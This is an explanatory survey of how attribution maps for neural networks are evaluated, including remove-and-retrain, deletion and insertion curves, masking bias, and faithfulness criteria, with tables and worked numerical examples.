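Statisticians reached a similar conclusion about tables of data. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) criticize measuring a column's importance by shuffling its values and calculating how much the model's error increases without retraining. (This is Giles Hooker, not Sara Hooker, the first author of the ROAR paper.) If a table records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model's errors on those rows depend on how it extrapolates.

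Hooker and Mentch tested this on simulated data in which they set the effects of ten features, making five of them equal. When two of those five were strongly correlated, shuffling made them look more important than the other three, both in random forests and in small neural networks. Shuffling ranked all five equally in a linear model, which extrapolates correctly here. The exaggeration disappeared when Hooker and Mentch removed or shuffled a feature and then trained a new model. In real records of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under one common shuffling measure but quite unimportant after retraining.

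### The procedure

ROAR applies the same remedy to attribution maps, with a different set of deletions for each picture. The steps are:

1. Train a network on the original pictures and compute an attribution map for every training and test picture.
2. Rank the pixels of each picture by score.
3. In every picture, replace the top fraction $t$ of pixels with the mean value of each colour channel.
4. Train a new network of the same architecture, starting from random weights, on the altered training pictures. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
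5. Repeat the training five times and average the accuracies, since two runs never give exactly the same network.
6. Do all this for several values of $t$, and again with two control rankings, one random and one from the Sobel edge filter.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) specifies in its pseudocode that the map in the first step explains the class the network predicts, so deciding which pixels to delete doesn't require the true labels of the test pictures.

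Write $A_t(g)$ for the average accuracy after the top fraction $t$ under ranking $g$ has gone. A method beats random choice at that fraction if

$$A_t(g) < A_t(g_{\text{random}})$$

and the best method is the one with the lowest accuracy. The score is only relative. Nobody can say in advance how far the accuracy ought to fall when a perfect map guides the deletion of half the pixels, because that depends on how the information is spread over the photographs. The two controls, which ignore the network, provide a scale.

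The procedure also works for tables. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies it to census data on income and to records of credit card defaults. The paper produces a single ranking of the columns by averaging the scores over all the people in the training data, then replaces the top columns with their means for everyone. It summarizes the results as the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction of columns removed.

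### Sixteen inputs, four of them informative

Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data in which they knew where the information was. Each example is a list of 16 numbers with a label $y$ of 0 or 1:

$$x = \frac{a\,z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each example has its own $z$, $\eta$ and 16 entries of $\varepsilon$, all drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The lists $a$ and $d$ are the same for every example. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only the first four inputs depend on $z$, which decides the label. All 16 inputs share the noise term $d\,\eta$, which is roughly ten times as strong as the signal.

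"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" compares three rankings of the inputs to a linear model: the correct one, with the four informative inputs first; a random one; and the reverse of the correct one, which is the worst possible because it puts the 12 uninformative inputs first. In the deletion test without retraining, accuracy fell quickly under the worst ranking, which would have been taken as a sign that the ranking was good. Under ROAR, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the inputs had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

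*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper with three of the same authors, explains why the fitted model can perform worse after losing inputs that carry no information about the label. In its example, one input is the quantity to predict plus some noise, and the other is the same noise alone. The best linear model subtracts the second from the first. The second input reveals nothing about the answer on its own, but the model needs it to cancel the noise, so replacing it with a constant puts the noise back into the output.

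The linear model in the ROAR example can use the 12 uninformative inputs in the same way, to cancel $\eta$. Once those inputs are removed, a retrained model can cancel $\eta$ with the four that remain. For example, if two of these were $2z + \eta$ and $z + \eta$, subtracting the second from the first would leave $z$.

The example proves that a deletion test without retraining can be badly wrong about where the information about the label lies, but not that it is wrong about what the fitted model uses. Changing any of the 12 inputs changes that model's output, so the model uses them by the interventional definition. Although the upside-down ranking is the worst possible guide to the data, it is not necessarily the worst guide to the model.

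### Eighteen methods on three sets of photographs

Hooker and colleagues published their main experiment in 2018 and extended it in 2019. They used ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and three datasets: ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels, based on gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They used each of these three methods alone and inside the wrappers SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combined 15 noisy copies of each picture.

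Removing five fractions, and keeping the same five in a companion experiment, required 540 altered datasets. With five training runs on each, the total was 2,700 networks.

The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy, in per cent, after the highest-scoring 90% of pixels were removed. The table's three wrappers are applied to gradients.

| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
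|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 70.10 | 83.14 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

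Each figure is the accuracy of a new network trained on only the tenth of each image's pixels that the map ranked lowest, so high accuracy counts against the map. On ImageNet, the network reached 70.38% with the pixels left by Guided Backpropagation, compared with 63.53% with a random tenth. The pixels that Guided Backpropagation marked as least important therefore gave the network more information about the class than randomly chosen pixels did. With VarGrad, accuracy was only 10.41%, so the remaining pixels held little usable information.

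The gap of about three points between the gradient and random choice on ImageNet is unlikely to be an accident of training, because the five random-deletion runs differed very little (63.53 ± 0.13). At this fraction, all three basic methods did worse than the Sobel filter on every dataset. In the same experiment without retraining, all three had seemed to work, because accuracy fell steeply whichever was used to choose the pixels.

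Hooker and colleagues conclude that the basic methods are no better than random choice, though their figures contain small exceptions. When only 10% of the pixels were removed, Guided Backpropagation beat random choice on all three datasets, by between 0.4 and 1.6 points. With SmoothGrad wrapped around it, it stayed ahead on Food 101 until half the pixels were removed. But these gains are much smaller than those of the two best wrappers. On ImageNet, removing half the pixels with SmoothGrad-Squared cut accuracy to 41.55%, against 69.13% for random removal.

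In the table's strangest result, removing the 90% of each Birdsnap photograph that SmoothGrad ranked most important lowered the retrained network's accuracy by only 1.6 points. An uninformative ranking would have had the same effect as random removal, which lowered accuracy by 28 points. The 10% that SmoothGrad ranked least important must therefore have been unusually useful to the retrained network.

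### What squaring changes

Squaring the scores before averaging them moved SmoothGrad from near the bottom of the comparison to near the top. Hooker and colleagues therefore tried squaring without the noisy copies. Squaring a single map puts its scores in the same order as dropping their minus signs.

When the scores were squared, the basic methods did slightly better than random choice. Guided Backpropagation gained the most, about 8.4 points at 90% removal. Hooker and colleagues inferred that a score's size may be more informative than its sign, because evidence against a class can matter as much to a prediction as evidence for it. The result also weakens the case against gradient maps. Simonyan and colleagues originally defined these with absolute slopes, so the squared version is closer to their method than the signed version in the table.

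Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, explain how the signs of attribution scores can spoil the test. Suppose 100 photographs show a wheel, 60 of them of cars and 40 of bicycles. The original network treats a wheel as stronger evidence for "car" than for "bicycle", so the wheel gets a positive score in the car photographs and a negative one in the bicycle photographs. Removing the highest-scored pixels then deletes the wheels of the cars and leaves those of the bicycles. Before the deletion, a photograph with a wheel showed a bicycle with probability 0.4. Afterwards it shows a bicycle for certain, so the wheel is more informative than before, and a retrained network can exploit this.

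Cai and colleagues also repeated the comparison on three smaller datasets and again found the signed methods worse than random choice. On MNIST, with 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy was 78.62% after random deletion and 97.02% after deletion guided by Integrated Gradients. Some of their altered digits show how this can happen, since the pixels with negative scores form a 1 in a handwritten 7 and a 4 in a handwritten 9.

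Removing signs does not fully explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because squaring alone brought only small gains. The two wrappers give similar maps because at most pixels the average slope is much smaller than the average squared slope. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods spread their deletions thinly over the picture. They left the reason to future work. Part of the reason may be the test itself, because Song and colleagues found that ROAR favours blurry maps, whose deletions form solid patches.

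### Keeping the important pixels instead

In the companion experiment, keep and retrain, Hooker and colleagues kept the highest-scored pixels and replaced the rest, so higher accuracy indicates a better map. They judged this a much weaker test because the methods' results were close together. When they kept a tenth of the pixels on ImageNet, accuracy ranged from 53.38% to 71.03%, compared with 10.41% to 70.38% when they removed the highest-scored nine tenths.

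Cai and colleagues dispute that judgement. They argue that the range under ROAR is wide because it compares signed methods, which suffer from the wheel problem, with unsigned ones, which largely escape it. The ImageNet figures support this argument. Among the six signed methods alone (the three basic ones, with and without SmoothGrad), the range is 5.5 points under ROAR and 4.1 under keep and retrain, so the two tests separate them about equally well. In Cai and colleagues' own experiments, Integrated Gradients ranked first under keep and retrain on all three datasets. On STL10, a collection of small colour photographs, accuracy with a tenth of the pixels kept was 71.99% for Integrated Gradients and 60.19% for random choice.

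Their account also makes sense of an oddity in the older data. On ImageNet, keeping only the tenth of the pixels with the highest Integrated Gradients scores gave an accuracy of 70.38%, and keeping only the tenth with the lowest scores gave 68.20%. Both beat keeping a random tenth. One would expect this if the lowest-ranked pixels held strong negative evidence and the pixels that hardly matter ranked in the middle.

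The two tests can also give contradictory results. VarGrad applied to gradients had the best ImageNet result under ROAR and the worst under keep and retrain, where it scored 53.38%, ten points below random choice. When only the top tenth of pixels was kept, the plain gradient beat it on all three datasets. Perhaps VarGrad's top tenth is a compact piece of the object, which shows less of the scene than pixels scattered over the whole picture. If so, the pixels whose removal hurts accuracy most are not the ones that give the best accuracy on their own, and anyone who claims that a method finds "the important pixels" has to specify which kind they mean.

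### What a drop in accuracy can mean

ROAR trains new networks, so Hooker and colleagues had to explain why the result is still evidence about an attribution map of the original network. They do this by distinguishing the possible outcomes.

If accuracy drops, especially if it drops further than under random removal, they consider it very likely that the removed inputs were informative to the original network. This is an inference from the new network to the old one, and it is plausible because both have the same architecture and learned the same task. Later papers often leave out the "very likely". *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that when its method was used to remove half the pixels from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the accuracy of retrained networks fell to about 30%. It concludes that the method most accurately identifies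 the features essential to the model's decisions. But retrained accuracy directly shows only how much information about the class was left in the pictures.

If accuracy does not drop after retraining, one explanation is that the removed inputs were useless to the network. Hooker and colleagues also count inputs as useless if they carry information in a form that this kind of model can't use. If this explanation is right, the map should not have highlighted those inputs, and ROAR correctly gives it a poor score.

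The other explanation is redundancy. The removed inputs may have mattered to the original network, but the new network could use other inputs that carried the same information. If inputs are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed. Hooker and colleagues therefore measure accuracy after removing several different fractions of the inputs, expecting that a good map will eventually remove all the copies. Hooker and Mentch saw the same effect when retraining lowered the importance of correlated features, because each could stand in for the other. They recommend removing such features in pairs.

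Measuring at several fractions helps only if the map also gives the copies high scores. There is no reason to expect this if the network ignores the copies, so Hooker and colleagues exclude some models. One type is a model that selects its features, for instance through L1 regularization, a training penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. For these models, they advise masking the ignored inputs before retraining so that the new model can't use them.

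Hooker and colleagues also exclude decision stumps, which are very simple classifiers that use only part of the input. Suppose there are four features, A and D each reveal the label, and the stump uses only A. A correct map ranks A first and gives the rest zero, so their order is arbitrary, say B, C, D. Removing the top three features leaves D, and a new stump trained on D classifies perfectly. A random ranking removes both A and D from half of the examples, which lowers accuracy and makes the ranking appear better than the correct map. For such models, they recommend recomputing the scores after each round of retraining. This was not feasible in their own experiments, and they consider it unnecessary for deep networks, in which every input can contribute to the prediction.

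That defence is weaker than it looks, because an input that can contribute may still contribute almost nothing. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, one reviewer admired how ROAR handles redundancy, since a retrained network will find whatever information is left, but asked what the test really measures. The reviewer described a network that classifies handwritten digits by telltale marks in the corners of the pictures. A faithful map would highlight only the corners. Once the corners are removed, a new network can learn to read the digits, so accuracy hardly drops and the map scores poorly. A map that also highlighted the digits, which the original network ignored, would score better.

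## The view that importance must be measured on the trained network itself

Whether a network uses a feature depends on how its output responds when the feature changes, so the most direct check is to change the feature and measure the output. For example, if a classifier relies on marks in the corners of a picture that reveal its class, the same classifier can only guess once the corners are painted over. That result doesn't depend on what another network could learn from the rest of the picture.

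People sometimes need an explanation of one particular model. A US lender that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires that these "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, take this to mean that the reasons must be accurate about the model that made the decision. A new model trained without income data might refuse the same people on other grounds, but its refusals wouldn't tell an applicant whether income counted against them in the original decision.

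ROAR also scores a whole attribution method rather than a single map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) excluded it partly for this reason. A doctor looking at the map of one X-ray needs to know whether that map is right, and intervening on that X-ray addresses the question.

### Destroying a picture in the order of the map

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a general test for colour pictures, called region perturbation. They divide a picture into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, rank the squares by their scores in the map, and fill them one after another with random colours, starting with the most relevant. After each step they record the network's score $f$ for the class it originally predicted. With $x^{(k)}$ for the picture after $k$ squares, $L$ for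 the number of steps and angle brackets for the average over all pictures, the result is the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

A larger area means that the score falls faster, which indicates a better map. Samek and colleagues chose random colours because they count a region as highly relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score.

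Samek and colleagues applied the test to two published classifiers, which they left unchanged, using 5,040 pictures from each of three collections. They destroyed 100 squares in each picture, or 15.7% of it. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the largest area on all three collections, and gradient maps had the smallest. On SUN397, the gradient maps did worse than a random order. The classifier used there had been trained on a different collection, and they suggest that its gradients were uninformative on pictures so unlike its training pictures.

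Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the two curves that later researchers use most. For the deletion curve, they set pixels to a constant value, starting with those the map ranks most important, until none of the original pixels remain, and plot the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. For the insertion curve, they start from a heavily blurred copy and restore the original pixels in the same order. A good map has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

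Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "owl", and two maps rank its pixels differently. Removing the pixels in quarters gives these probabilities:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Joining the points with straight lines, the area under the curve for map A is

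$$0.25\left(\frac{0.9}{2} + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + \frac{0.1}{2}\right) = 0.30$$

and for map B it is 0.55, so map A is better. Both curves start at the intact picture and end at the blank one, so only the order of removal separates them. Samek and colleagues' formula gives 0.56 for map A and 0.36 for map B, which is the same verdict, since there a larger number is better.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.123 and an insertion area of 0.677. Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, RISE, did better on both, with 0.108 and 0.727. RISE masks a picture at random thousands of times and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the network gives the class when it sees the masked picture. Because RISE builds its maps by masking, it may have an advantage in tests that also use masking.

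Researchers still rely on these curves. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, applied them to a network that forecasts grocery sales, measuring how much the forecast changed as inputs were removed. Across 30 randomly chosen series, each covering one product in one store, the map's order scored higher than a random order by an average of 0.22 on deletion and 0.27 on insertion. The standard deviations across series were 0.24 and 0.44, so the method works on average but may fail for any one forecast. Kechyn also points out that a high score for promotions means the model relies on the promotion data, not that promotions cause sales.

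### What a black square adds to a picture

Hooker and colleagues argued for retraining on the grounds that a network may fail on a damaged picture simply because it never trained on such pictures. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) give examples of these failures in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. As they removed more patches, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". For a flatworm with randomly chosen patches missing, the network predicted "crossword puzzle", which black squares on a grid resemble. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and by the time a quarter of the picture was black, the predictions had little to do with the photograph.

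The fall in the output therefore combines the effect of losing the patch with the network's response to a black square. That response is a real property of the network, but it doesn't tell the person reading the map how the network responds to the flatworm.

The confusion can make a deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues computed maps with LIME, a method that switches patches off in random combinations and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. They then removed the patches ranked highest by each of four maps: one made for the ResNet-50 being tested, one for a copy trained from a different random start, one for a different architecture, and a random one. Removing the patches changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate for all four maps.

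### Softer fillings

The simplest remedy is to change what replaces the pixels without changing the network. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that restoring an oval region on a plain canvas might lead the network to classify it as a balloon, so they start the insertion curve from a blurred image, which avoids sharp boundaries around the restored parts. They didn't use blur for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings. This approach still tests the original network, but the result depends on what replaces the pixels.

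Scores also depend on whether the test deletes or inserts parts of the image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion because the first deletions leave the image close to the original, whereas insertion starts from a black canvas, far from the original. It also finds that spread-out maps do better on insertion because they restore more secondary information early. Some of a method's advantage may therefore come from how spread out its maps are.

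A generative model can produce more realistic fillings. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) shift a picture away from the direction its attribution map indicates, add a little noise, and use a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise from pictures) to make the result look close to a real picture. They then train a new network on these pictures, so they don't test the original. Other researchers could show such pictures to the original network instead, but the generator may restore the feature the test was meant to remove. If someone cuts out a dog's snout, the most plausible filling is another snout, and the network's output would hardly change even if it relied on snouts.

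### How unstable the scores are

Tomsett and colleagues measured how much such choices affect the results. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and computed five kinds of map for all 10,000 test pictures. The five were gradient maps, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation), and the Sobel edge filter. SHAP credits each feature with its average effect over all the orders in which features could be added.

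When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input did best if the pixels were filled with the average colour, and SHAP did best if they were filled with random colours. They also removed the least relevant pixels first, where a good map should cause only a slow fall. This nearly reversed the ranking, with the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition doing best and gradient times input worst. They attribute the edge filter's success to the low scores it gives large blocks of even colour, because replacing these with the average colour removes little that the network needs.

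They then checked whether a test ranks the methods in the same order for each picture. Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 if every picture gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The table leaves out the edge filter. Its first two rows are for removing 100 pixels, and the last is for a test that changes one pixel at a time and correlates the change in output with the pixel's score.

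| Test | Filled with average colour | Filled with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest value in any version was 0.48, and that version included the edge filter, which raised the agreement by consistently ranking poorly in that test. A method that clearly wins on average may therefore still produce a worse map than its rivals for a particular picture. The tests also agreed poorly with each other. For maps of a single method, the correlation between the one-pixel test and the most-relevant-first test ranged from 0.00 to 0.34. Tomsett and colleagues used only one network and one dataset, and they present the results as proof that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. Sarpong and Commey conclude from the study that researchers should use several tests and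 report where the tests disagree.

Some of this disagreement would remain even if pixels could be removed perfectly. Suppose a photograph shows two wheels, either of which is enough for the network to answer "car", and a map highlights only one. The map does well on a test of whether the highlighted features suffice, because the network still answers "car" when only that wheel is kept. It does badly on a test of whether the output depends on those features, because removing the wheel doesn't change the answer. Shanklin and colleagues prove that common tests of these two kinds can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that calling an explanation "faithful" does not specify what can be inferred from it about the model, and that the test has to be chosen according to what people will use the explanation for.

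### Networks that accept gaps

Some architectures can process a picture with parts missing. A vision transformer works on separate patches, so Jain and colleagues could leave patches out without putting anything in their place. The transformer's prediction often stayed the same with large parts of the picture gone, and when it changed, it was usually to a related class. The comparison of four maps now gave a sensible result. Predictions changed fastest when patches were removed according to the transformer's own map, and second fastest with the map from a copy that had a different random start. Using the ResNet's map or the random one had little effect.

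Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks with half the patches removed at random. This made the ResNet much more stable and barely affected the transformer. Researchers can therefore test the original transformer without retraining it. But this doesn't help someone who has to explain a ResNet, because a convolutional network must receive a value for every pixel.

For such networks, researchers have trained substitutes. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, propose EVAL-X, a separate network $q$ that learns to predict the label $y$ from a picture $x$ with about half its features hidden. Training maximises

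$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x, r))\big]$$

where $r$ keeps or hides each feature with probability 1/2 and $m(x,r)$ is the picture with the hidden features replaced by a special marker. If training succeeds fully, $q$ gives the correct probability of each label for any subset of features. To evaluate a map, one keeps the features it selects and measures how well $q$ predicts from them.

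Hiding features at random matters because a chosen mask can carry information about the answer. Jethani and colleagues describe two networks trained together, one to select a single pixel of a handwritten digit and the other to identify the digit from that pixel. The pair was right 96% of the time because the first network classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. EVAL-X is trained on random masks, so it can't learn such a code.

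But EVAL-X is a separate network from the one being explained, and because it is trained on true labels, it measures which features are informative. It could instead be trained on the original network's predictions, which Jethani and colleagues' definition of relevant features allows. Even then, it can use visible features to make up for hidden ones. If the highway is hidden from an image given to the car classifier that relies on it, the substitute can still predict the original's output of "car", because the visible car makes a highway likely. The substitute's output hardly falls, although the original depends on the highway.

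A fine-tuned copy, which starts from the original's weights and trains a little longer, stays closer to the original. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, make such a copy by training it on pictures from which they have randomly removed up to a fraction $\beta$ of the pixels. In the test they remove only some of the highlighted pixels, again at random. If a map highlights $s$ of a picture's $d$ pixels and the tester wants to remove a fraction $\alpha$ of those, the number removed is

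$$\min(\alpha s,\; \beta d)$$

If a picture has 10,000 pixels, a map highlights 4,000 of them, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the test removes 1,000 pixels instead of 2,000. This limit ensures that the damage never exceeds the level used in the copy's training. The score is the copy's accuracy before the removal minus its accuracy afterwards. The same copy can be used to test every attribution method, whereas ROAR requires new networks for each one.

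Zheng and colleagues checked their test by adding increasing amounts of random noise to an attribution method's maps, so that they knew the correct ranking in advance. Their test recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did on images, time series and text. The plain deletion test sometimes ranked completely random maps above maps that matched the known answer. The check depends on the original maps being good, since adding noise to a bad map need not make it worse. Also, although the copy closely resembles the original network, it has been trained to cope with missing pixels, which may change what it relies on.

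Researchers can test the same network they want to explain if its training includes masking before it is put to use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this by fine-tuning language models on text with masked words, so that a masked word is a normal input for the model people end up using. A network already in use would have to be replaced with a new one, and testing the new network doesn't show which features the old one used to make its decisions.

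### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend this approach from fine-tuning to the whole of training. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and learns by restoring masked words. To score the input word $i$, they mask it and measure the change in the output score $\ell_y$ of the word $y$ that the model produced:

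$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

They also give a definition of faithfulness with two conditions, which brings together the case for interventions and the main objection to them. The first is agreement. If $\hat{\Delta}$ is the change in output that the attribution scores predict for an intervention and $\Delta$ is the change that actually occurs, then

$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

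for a chosen tolerance $\xi$. The second is validity: the model must have trained on inputs altered in this way, or its training must have prepared it for them explicitly. Gradients often fail on agreement, because they measure the effect of tiny changes and people want to know about large ones. Blacking out patches of a ResNet's input fails on validity, however well the scores predict the result.

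An attribution score automatically agrees with the result of an intervention if it is defined as that result, as $\alpha_i$ is for masking a single word. But such scores may not predict the effect of masking several words at once. Suppose a model judges "a dull, tedious film" to be negative. Masking either adjective alone lowers the output score by 0.1, because the other remains, but masking both lowers it by 2. The two attribution scores add up to a predicted fall of only 0.2, so with a tolerance of 0.5 they pass the test for each word but fail it for the pair. A claim of faithfulness is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the interventions it covers.

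### A test on features inside a language model

Interventions can also target features inside a network. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the language model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their autoencoder used 32,768 features to represent activity in the model's seventh layer.

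They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. One probe was linear and the other had a hidden layer. They computed SHAP scores and two gradient-based scores for each feature's influence on the probe. Then they set a feature to zero (ablation) or added to it (steering) in GPT-2 itself, and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

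For the 116 features in the main steering test, the rank correlation between the size of the SHAP score and the size of the effect was 0.256 with the linear probe and 0.279 with the second probe. SHAP did not predict the direction of the effect, with correlations of −0.054 and −0.157, neither distinguishable from zero. Yet in the second probe the three attribution methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, far more strongly than with the measured effects, so their agreement is poor evidence that any of them is right. Even the weak correlations for size are uncertain, because when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with ten random samples of 20 features, none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

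They also edited sentences so that they knew where the change came from. When they added a short clause with a sentiment word, SHAP ranked a feature whose activity had changed higher than an unrelated one 79.2% of the time. When they deleted a sentiment word, it did so 52.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They suspect a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each changing too little to stand out.

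These results are weaker evidence against SHAP than they appear, because SHAP's scores explain the probe, while the interventions act on GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison because they wanted to know which features matter to the language model. But SHAP's scores could describe the probe perfectly and still correlate poorly with the interventions' effects if the probe relies on features that GPT-2 doesn't use when it chooses between "wonderful" and "awful". The validity condition gives another reason for doubt, because GPT-2 never trained with edited features. Xie and Al-Moubayed scaled each addition to the feature's usual activity, but some of the measured effects may still reflect how the model handles unfamiliar internal states.

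## A three-feature example in which the tests give different answers

The randomization, deletion and retraining tests can disagree even about a network with only three inputs. In the following artificial dataset, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has these features:

$$x_1 = y, \qquad x_2 = x_1, \qquad x_3 = \pm 1 \text{ by a coin toss}$$

The trained network is $f(x) = 2x_1$. It predicts +1 when $f$ is positive and −1 when $f$ is negative, so it is always right. Flipping $x_1$ flips the prediction, so the network uses $x_1$. The copy $x_2$ is just as informative, but the network never learned to use it. A medical table that lists each patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit would pose the same problem if the network used only the Celsius column.

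Three maps compete to explain this network:

- The **gradient map** is $(2, 0, 0)$. It is correct.
- The **shifted map** moves every score of the gradient map one place to the right, and the last score to the front. This gives $(0, 2, 0)$, which depends on the weights but names the wrong feature.
- The **fixed map** is $(2, 1, 0)$ for every network. It happens to rank $x_1$ first here, but it also credits $x_2$, and it never consults the network.

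### The calculations

For the parameter randomization test, suppose the random weights are −0.4, 0.3 and 1.1. The gradient map becomes $(-0.4, 0.3, 1.1)$ and the shifted map becomes $(1.1, -0.4, 0.3)$, so both pass. The fixed map is still $(2, 1, 0)$ and fails.

The deletion test sets each map's top feature to its mean, which is 0 for all three features. The top feature in both the gradient map and the fixed map is $x_1$. Deleting it makes $f = 0$ for every example, so accuracy is 50% whichever answer the network gives. Replacing $x_1$ with a new coin toss also gives 50%. The top feature in the shifted map is $x_2$, which does not appear in $f$, so deleting it leaves accuracy at 100%.

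ROAR trains a new network on the features that are left. Removing one feature leaves at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$, whichever map is used. Either is enough to determine the label, so the new network scores 100% in all three cases.

For the second removal, the gradient map has a tie, because $x_2$ and $x_3$ both score zero. If chance removes $x_3$, the new network reads the label from $x_2$ and scores 100%. If chance removes $x_2$, only the coin toss remains and the score is 50%. The average is

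$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100\%) + \tfrac{1}{2}(50\%) = 75\%$$

The shifted map removes $x_2$ and then has a tie between $x_1$ and $x_3$, which also gives 75%. The fixed map has no tie and removes $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the new network has only the coin toss and scores 50%.

| Test | Gradient map (2, 0, 0) | Shifted map (0, 2, 0) | Fixed map (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized weights | pass | pass | fail |
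| Accuracy after deleting the top feature, same network | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| ROAR, one feature removed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ROAR, two features removed | 75% | 75% | 50% |

Lower accuracy means a better score for a map, and ROAR ranks the fixed map first. Because that map credits $x_2$, which the network never learned, ROAR removes the spare copy of the label. ROAR also doesn't distinguish the gradient map from the shifted one. Both score better than a random order, which leaves each feature in place a third of the time and so gives an average accuracy of $(100 + 100 + 50)/3 \approx 83\%$.

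Hooker and colleagues advise masking the inputs the network ignores before retraining. In this example, that means blanking $x_2$ and $x_3$ from the start. ROAR then gives 50%, 100% and 50% after one removal, the same results as the deletion test. But this requires knowing which features the network ignores, and people usually compute an attribution map to find that out.

### When no weight is exactly zero

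A weight of exactly zero is unusual in a trained deep network, so the example may look contrived. Small weights make matters worse, however. Consider two networks:

$$f_A = 2x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.05x_3, \qquad f_B = 2x_1 + 0.05x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

$f_A$ and $f_B$ give the same answer for every combination of feature values, since the term $2x_1$ always outweighs the other two. For $f_A$, the gradient map ranks $x_1$ and $x_2$ highest, and ROAR accuracy after removing them is 50%. For $f_B$, it ranks $x_1$ and $x_3$ highest, and accuracy after removing them is 100%, a worse result than removing features in a random order. The shifted map gets 100% for $f_A$ and 50% for $f_B$. Whether ROAR scores the correct map above the wrong one therefore depends on a difference between weights that never changes an answer.

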